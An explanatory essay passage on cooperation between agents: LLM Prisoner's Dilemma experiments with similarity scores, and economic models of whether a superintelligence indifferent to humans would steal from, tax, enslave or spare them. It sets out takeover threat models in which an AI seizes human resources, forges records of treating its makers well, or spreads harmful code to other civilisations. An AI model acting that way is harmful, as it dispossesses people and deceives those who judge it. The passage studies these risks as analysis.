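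Cooperation was much weaker in the three-player public goods game from CoopEval. Of the five models in this test, only Gemini contributed at high rates, at scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed. Yet the threshold for b is again 1/2, because a contributor loses half a point and gains half a point from each partner that also contributes. The models may have focused on the chance that both partners would contribute, which is only 25% when b is 1/2, although one partner's contribution is enough to make up the loss.

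The wording also affected whether some models cooperated. When the researchers described difference instead of similarity (for example, a 20% difference instead of an 80% similarity), Claude defected at every level, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini hardly changed.

### Where the score comes from

A similarity score is useful only if it measures something relevant to the present choice. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of ten sources. These included questions on decision theory, moral dilemmas, a personality test, a survey of interest in activities such as driving a bus, and the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. Two of the sources were coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent.

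The source of the score made little difference. GPT 5.4 mini always defected, while Gemini and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to meaningful ones. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random scores as noise, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score was 100%. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite research in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

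The researchers then compared real answers from the five models on four tests. They calculated scores from how often the models agreed, and also asked each model to judge its similarity to another after seeing the other's answers and reasoning. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma with each kind of score. Here are their average payoffs, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2:

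| Test behind the score | Calculated score | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the expert exam, the models' answers differed so much that the models almost always defected when given the calculated similarity scores. When they judged similarity themselves, they rated each other as highly similar and cooperated much more. Their judgements also depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged. Tewolde concludes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents tend to overestimate their similarity to others.

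With the calculated scores from the moral and personality tests, the models obtained about 72% of the possible gain from cooperating. Kundu and colleagues place this just above mediation in a rough comparison with CoopEval. But their result comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, while the CoopEval figures are averages over four games. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts all did better than 72%.

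### Similarity between strangers

Agents of unknown origin can't assume that they reason alike. Hofstadter's friends shared a culture but still split 14 to 6. The language models had learned from overlapping data, yet GPT 5.4 mini and most of the other models drew opposite conclusions from the same score. If reasoning about this problem were as uniform as arithmetic, agents with so much in common should have agreed.

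However, two agents need only a strong enough connection between their choices in this one game, not a shared origin or values. The two charitable funds could use the same decision procedure to pursue different goals. Two spacecraft might find evidence of such a connection by watching each other. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that AI agents consistently came to cooperate in simple social dilemmas when they planned ahead. In their model, an agent infers from its partner's behaviour whether the two are similar, then treats its own decision as evidence of the partner's.

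The craft could each play against the same simple machine and compare their moves. If they responded alike in many varied games, each would have some reason to expect the other to choose as it does in the exchange of canisters. They should include games in which different decision procedures lead to different moves, since almost any two competent agents would make the same moves in easy games. An exploiter could still copy the other craft's moves during the comparison and defect in the exchange.

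A craft can allow for possible deception by multiplying b by the chance that the evidence is genuine. Suppose it receives a score that puts b at 80%, but thinks there is a 40% chance that an exploiter forged the score. An exploiter would defect whatever the craft did, so the overall b is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. That is just below the threshold, so the craft should defect.

If the score is genuine and b is close to 1, the other craft can't profit by planning a betrayal, because the same reasoning would lead its partner to betray it too. The danger is an agent that seems similar but reasons differently. At the standard payoffs, it gains 2 points by persuading its partner to cooperate, so it will claim to be similar even if it isn't. Gemini and Claude would have been easy to exploit in Kundu and colleagues' experiment, since a score based on coin tosses could have won their cooperation.

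## Why would a stronger agent treat a weaker one well?

A stronger agent may have no selfish reason to treat a weaker one well, because reciprocity depends on the power to reward or punish. Suppose a spacecraft meets another that it could destroy without risk. At the standard payoffs, an exchange of canisters gives the stronger craft 2. If it takes the other's canister and keeps its own, it gets 3 and the weaker craft gets 0. The weaker craft can't retaliate by keeping its canister next time, as an equal partner could, so the stronger one can take 3 in every round. Superrationality doesn't help directly either, because a craft that can take the canister by force doesn't need the other's cooperation.

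### Sanctions and exit

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, looks for an answer in economic theories of bandits and autocrats. The stronger agent in the model is an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than the best humans, and it gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. The ASI can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then removes the humans' advantages one at a time.

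At first, humans can punish theft, for example by fining the ASI or limiting its electricity. The ASI would rather steal than trade, but would rather trade than be punished for stealing. Humans will punish theft only if they lose less by doing so than by accepting it. If the stolen zinc is worth 5 to them, and they would lose 3 by recovering it and punishing the ASI, their threat is credible and the ASI trades. If they would lose 7, they do better to accept the theft, so the ASI steals.

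In the second case, the ASI can evade any punishment, but equally strong ASIs control the neighbouring areas and humans can move some of their production there. The local ASI can now skim, which means taking little enough that the humans stay. Suppose it gets 3 once by stealing everything, 2 per round by skimming, and 1 per round after the humans have moved. If δ is the weight it gives the next round relative to this one, skimming is at least as good as stealing when

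δ ≥ (stealing − skimming) ÷ (stealing − later takings) = (3 − 2) ÷ (3 − 1) = 1/2

This is the same threshold as for cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, although the humans never punish the ASI. Theft is unattractive because it reduces the ASI's own future income.

Moving to a rival ASI helps the humans only if the rival takes less from them than they would lose by staying. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. If the ASIs colluded, the humans would have no useful alternative to staying.

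### A lasting stake in what the weaker party makes

In the third case, the humans cannot leave. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler who securely controls a territory has an "encompassing interest" in what it produces. People who lose everything have little reason to make more, so a patient ASI taxes them and leaves enough for them to keep working. With the same numbers as before, the ASI again prefers taxing to stealing when δ is at least 1/2.

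Thompson expects an ASI to be patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But some researchers want to make AI safer by building systems that care only about the short term, since these would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. This might backfire, because if such a system became powerful anyway, it would also have less reason to leave people anything.

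Even a patient ASI might not treat people well by human standards. Thompson accepts that it might enslave them, and argues that a patient slave-owner would still provide food, healthcare and education if these increased output. By the same reasoning, an ASI would provide nothing for people whose work was worth less than their upkeep.

### Payment in advance

In the last case, the ASI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in later output. Thompson adapts a model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa, in which producers protect themselves by having little to steal. The humans move first and decide how much zinc to make. With one set of numbers that fits the model, the ASI gets:

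| Humans produce | Steal | Buy | Ignore the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surplus | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only enough to live on | 1 | 3β, if it pays in advance | 2 |

The humans don't produce a surplus because the ASI would steal it. Stealing is then hardly worth the effort, so the ASI would rather ignore them. But it can do better by paying them now for zinc that they will make later. This is worthwhile for the ASI if 3β is at least 2, where β is the weight it gives to a delayed payoff, so β must be at least 2/3. The humans keep their side of the deal because the ASI would otherwise take what little they have.

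This result depends on limits that such a strong agent might not have. The ASI can't force the humans to work, although it could presumably threaten anyone who refused. It also doesn't take back its payment when it collects the zinc. The humans would be safer with a payment they could use up immediately, such as medical treatment, than with one they had to store.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the ASI takes everything from humans indefinitely, requires three conditions together: humans can't credibly punish the ASI, they can't leave, and the ASI is impatient.

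### Whether the weaker party's output stays worth having

If humans can't punish the ASI, their safety depends on their output being worth more to it than their land and energy. Thompson expects this because of comparative advantage. An ASI might be better than humans at mining zinc and still leave the mining to them so it can spend its time on work only it can do.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) explains comparative advantage with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs six hours to make 10 hot dogs and four hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs ten hours for either batch. To make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns without trading, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45. Both gain, even though Freedonia makes both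 goods faster.

However, this arithmetic assumes that Sylvania survives. Freedonia might gain more by taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky gives the examples of horses, which could end up at glue factories after cars arrived, and of Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more than their land to Europeans.

Suppose that in Thompson's model, the ASI steals everything and replaces the humans with machines, so that it gets 2.5 per round from their land instead of 1. The threshold for δ becomes (3 − 2) ÷ (3 − 2.5) = 2, which no agent can meet because δ can't be more than 1. Once the land is worth more without the humans than the tax they pay, even a patient ASI could bring about the worst outcome. Impatience is therefore necessary for that outcome only while human output remains valuable enough.

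There are reasons to doubt that a stronger agent would treat a weaker one well. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do any kind of work, given enough computing power. People still earn wages, and on average higher ones than before, because their work frees computing power for other uses. But their wages can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and their share of total income approaches zero as computing power grows. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^54 for all the computers of the distant future. Ten billion brains would then provide about one part in 10^26 of the total computing power.

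People in Restrepo's model could live comfortably on their wages because it is a market economy, where nobody takes their property. An ASI that could take that property would compare what people produce with what they use. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and growing its food takes much more power than that in sunlight. If a machine could do the same work with less energy, the ASI would gain by giving the energy to the machine.

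People's physical work may remain valuable for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that machines often need enormous computing power for things people find easy, such as seeing and moving. If essential physical tasks need enough computing power, people could keep doing them for a long time, or indefinitely if computing power stays limited. This would improve their position, but an ASI could try to design better machines.

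A stronger agent has more reason to seize a weaker one's resources as the difference in their abilities grows. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person makes one cat video with energy that an AI could use to make 500. If the AI wants cat videos, it gains by trying to seize the energy whenever its chance of success is above 1 in 500, assuming it loses only the one video it could have bought if it fails. Comparative advantage therefore leads to trade only when something else already protects the weaker party.

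A weaker agent may also have something valuable but no way to trade it. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning narrow pipes, if anyone could tell them what to do and what they would get in return. Grace therefore considers it broadly wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that humans don't trade with ants because ants have nothing to offer and humans could take it if they did. A weak spacecraft needs a shared code even more than a strong one does, because it may survive only if it can explain what it has to offer.

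Thompson also considers an ASI that wants nothing humans own but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. Humans might pay it to do less harm, but it is hard to see what they could offer an ASI that could supply all its own needs.

### The threat of someone stronger

Another argument is that sparing the weak could serve as insurance. A strong agent may one day meet a stronger one, which could judge it by how it treated weaker agents. This argument applies even if the weak have nothing to offer.

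Let c be what the agent gives up by sparing a weaker one, and m the chance that it will meet a stronger one. Let r be the amount by which sparing the weak raises its own chance of being spared in that meeting, and L what it would lose if it were not spared. Sparing pays when

m × r × L > c

Suppose the agent gives up c by sparing the weak and would lose 1,000c if a stronger agent did not spare it. If it has a 1% chance of meeting a stronger agent, and sparing the weak raises its chance of being spared by 10 percentage points, its expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000c = c, so it only breaks even.

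At the standard payoffs, the stakes are much less favourable to sparing. The stronger craft gets 2 instead of 3 if it spares the weaker one, so c is 1. When it meets a stronger agent, it gets 2 if that agent spares it and 0 otherwise, so L is 2. Sparing is worthwhile only if m × r is above 1/2. Even if every stronger agent followed the rule, the craft would have to think it more likely than not that it would meet one.

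The argument works better when the agent gives up little by sparing the weak and has a great deal to lose. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, the same fraction as $77 of a $170 billion fortune, and argues that an ASI with no interest in humans would not give up even this much for them. But if the ASI gave up only this sunlight by sparing Earth, and a stronger agent could take away all the sunlight it collects, L would be about 2.2 billion times c. Sparing Earth would then be worthwhile even if the chance of meeting a stronger agent were one in a million and r were only a tenth of a percentage point.

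Such small numbers are a poor basis for a decision, because the ASI could hardly tell a chance of one in a million from one in a trillion. r might even be negative, since a stronger agent might prefer those who waste nothing on the weak, or might want fewer potential rivals. The meeting could also be very far away. If the ASI gives each year 1% less weight than the year before, a loss in 1,000 years counts about 1/23,000 as much as the same loss today.

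The value of r also depends on what other agents do. If they all spare anyone who has spared the weak and take from everyone else, breaking the rule is risky. If they all take from anyone weaker, r is 0 and sparing is a loss. Both patterns can be equilibria, much as cooperation and constant defection both can in repeated games.

### When agents know their rank

The argument can also fail when all the agents know their order of strength. In a group of ten such spacecraft, the strongest has nobody to fear, so it takes from the others. The second strongest knows that the strongest will take from it however it behaves, so it has no reason to spare the weaker craft either. The third can predict what the second will do, and the same reasoning continues down to the weakest craft, which has nobody weaker to take from.

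Uncertainty about rank stops a stronger craft from mistreating weaker ones, because no craft can be sure that it is the strongest. If ten craft have no information about their ranks, each has a 90% chance of being weaker than at least one other.

But agents learn about their rank from experience. Suppose a craft meets others at random and has been stronger than all k of those it has met so far. The chance that at least one of the next n will be stronger is

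n ÷ (n + k + 1)

Before a craft's first meeting, the chance that the other craft will be stronger is 1/2. After it has met 98 craft, all weaker, the chance that the next one will be stronger is only 1%. Over 100 more meetings, though, its chance of meeting at least one stronger craft is still about 50%. A craft that keeps meeting weaker ones is the most able to harm them, and it has less and less reason to spare them unless it expects to keep meeting strangers for a long time.

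### One-way chains of benefit

Agents might still help others who can never repay them if they all reason alike. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates this with a game called the donation ladder. Each player on a long list either gives $5 to the next player or keeps $2. Nobody can give to the first player, and the last has nobody to give to. The players are selfish and don't know their positions, but they know they all make decisions in similar ways.

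Repeating the game would not give a causal reasoner a reason to help, because no benefit ever returns to the giver. An evidential reasoner has a reason even in a single round, because if it gives, the player before it has probably given too. Giving pays if it raises the probability of receiving a gift by more than 2/5, since a gift is worth $5 to the recipient and costs the giver $2.

In this game, an agent's decision to help a weaker one is evidence that agents stronger than itself have made the same decision, so the agent doesn't have to find out how anyone treated the weak. In the formula for sparing, r would measure how strong this evidence is, though a causal reasoner would ignore the evidence.

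If the players know their positions, the first has no reason to give, and the same unravelling follows. Oesterheld imagines that player 42 keeps the money only because it has thought about what the previous 41 will do. Players in the middle might do better if they didn't follow the reasoning that far. People might be able to stop short, but a superintelligent agent probably couldn't help noticing where the reasoning led.

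Cooperation can survive if the players commit to it before they learn their positions. It can also survive if they are "updateless", meaning that they follow the plan that would have seemed best before they learned them. The first player would still get more by breaking the plan, so cooperation depends on how that player makes decisions.

Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to civilisations. A leader discovers a more primitive, poorly defended civilisation, and advisers recommend destroying it for its resources. If most civilisations hide their strength, the leader can't tell how many are more powerful, and so has a reason to refuse, provided that the leaders of stronger civilisations reason similarly. If every civilisation displayed its power, the strongest would know that it had nothing to fear. But a craft that hides its strength can't easily reassure a stranger that it is harmless.

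This protection covers only some weaker agents. Oesterheld argues that superrational agents can safely refuse to help those who don't reason superrationally, because other superrational agents would have no reason to exclude them for refusing. A weaker agent would therefore have to show how it makes decisions, and many people might not qualify, as most of Hofstadter's friends would not have.

### The costs of alliance and the missing evidence

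Agents that agreed to spare the weak would form a kind of alliance, and membership could require much more than giving up a little sunlight. Members would have to keep and check records of each other's behavior, and defend the weak against outsiders. They would also have to decide whom to protect, because an ASI could hardly use a planet if the rule protected every bacterium.

Sparing weaker agents might leave the alliance weaker than its enemies. If it reduced an agent's annual growth rate by 0.1 percentage points, then after 1,000 years the agent would have about 37% of the resources of a rival that started with the same amount and spared nobody. The stronger agent it eventually met might be that rival. An alliance could make up for this if its members gained enough by pooling their knowledge and defences, but they would first have to find each other.

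Nobody has detected a civilisation stronger than humanity's. Any that exist may be hidden or too far away to detect, and they may not care how others have treated the weak. Norms that all civilisations might recognise could make them more likely to care, but a civilisation can recognise a norm without enforcing it. They would also need reliable evidence of that treatment, and an ASI that had destroyed its makers could forge a record of treating them well.

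The argument therefore gives an agent that is unsure whether it is alone some reason to spare the weak when doing so requires giving up very little. It gives almost no reason to an agent with good evidence that it is alone.

### A message to other civilisations

One proposal is to ask any stronger agents that may exist to judge an AI by how it treats humans. In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, James Miller and Alexey Turchin (2025) suggest broadcasting a radio message to warn other civilisations that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence. The message would advise listeners not to run any code from Earth until they have checked who controls it. It could also ask them to treat an AI more favourably if it has treated its makers well, and promise that humans will do the same for any AI the listeners build.

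The request is an attempt to raise r in the formula. Miller and Turchin expect the message would also become part of the AI's training data, which might lead it to take other civilisations more seriously.

They recommend aiming at Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. They argue that nearby civilisations probably know about Earth already. An AI would also have to wait about five million years, the round-trip time for light, before it could conclude that nobody was there.

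The warning might also slow the AI's expansion. Without the warning, the AI could send harmful code at the speed of light and take over any civilisation that ran the code. If it had to send ships at 90% of the speed of light instead, they would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning. Miller and Turchin think slower expansion would make taking over Earth slightly less attractive to the AI.

Existing transmitters, such as those that communicate with distant space probes, could send the message. Readers of *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* doubted that anyone would receive it. One reply suggested that advanced civilisations would have larger receivers. A reader then asked whether anyone had calculated this, and whether a receiver in Andromeda would need an antenna the size of a solar system. The reply was only that people who study messages to extraterrestrials probably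 had such calculations. Another reader asked why a civilisation would spend resources building such large receivers.

A civilisation that received the message would still have to understand it. The proposal mentions CosmicOS, a message written as a computer program. A reader asked whether physicists who had never seen the language could decode it without a guide, and the reply mentioned no test of this.

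Another difficulty, raised by one reader, is that a civilisation would benefit from the warning only during the couple of centuries between learning to detect radio signals and either destroying itself or becoming wiser. The reply was that although the chance of success was extremely low, the possible benefit was enormous and the downside tiny. The downside may not be tiny if, as another reader feared, the message gives a civilisation the idea of building an artificial mind. Some also worried that the message would attract hostile attention. Miller and Turchin consider this unlikely to matter, because Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years.

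The promise in the message is also weak. If a hostile AI took over Earth, humans could no longer reward or punish anyone else's AI, so listeners would have little reason to do humans a favour in the hope of getting one back.

The broadcast might influence an AI on Earth even if nobody else hears it. One reply to readers stressed that the broadcast would have to be public for this reason. But an AI could learn the argument by reading the proposal, without any broadcast. The broadcast would give the AI a further reason to spare humans only if the AI thought someone might receive the message and act on it.
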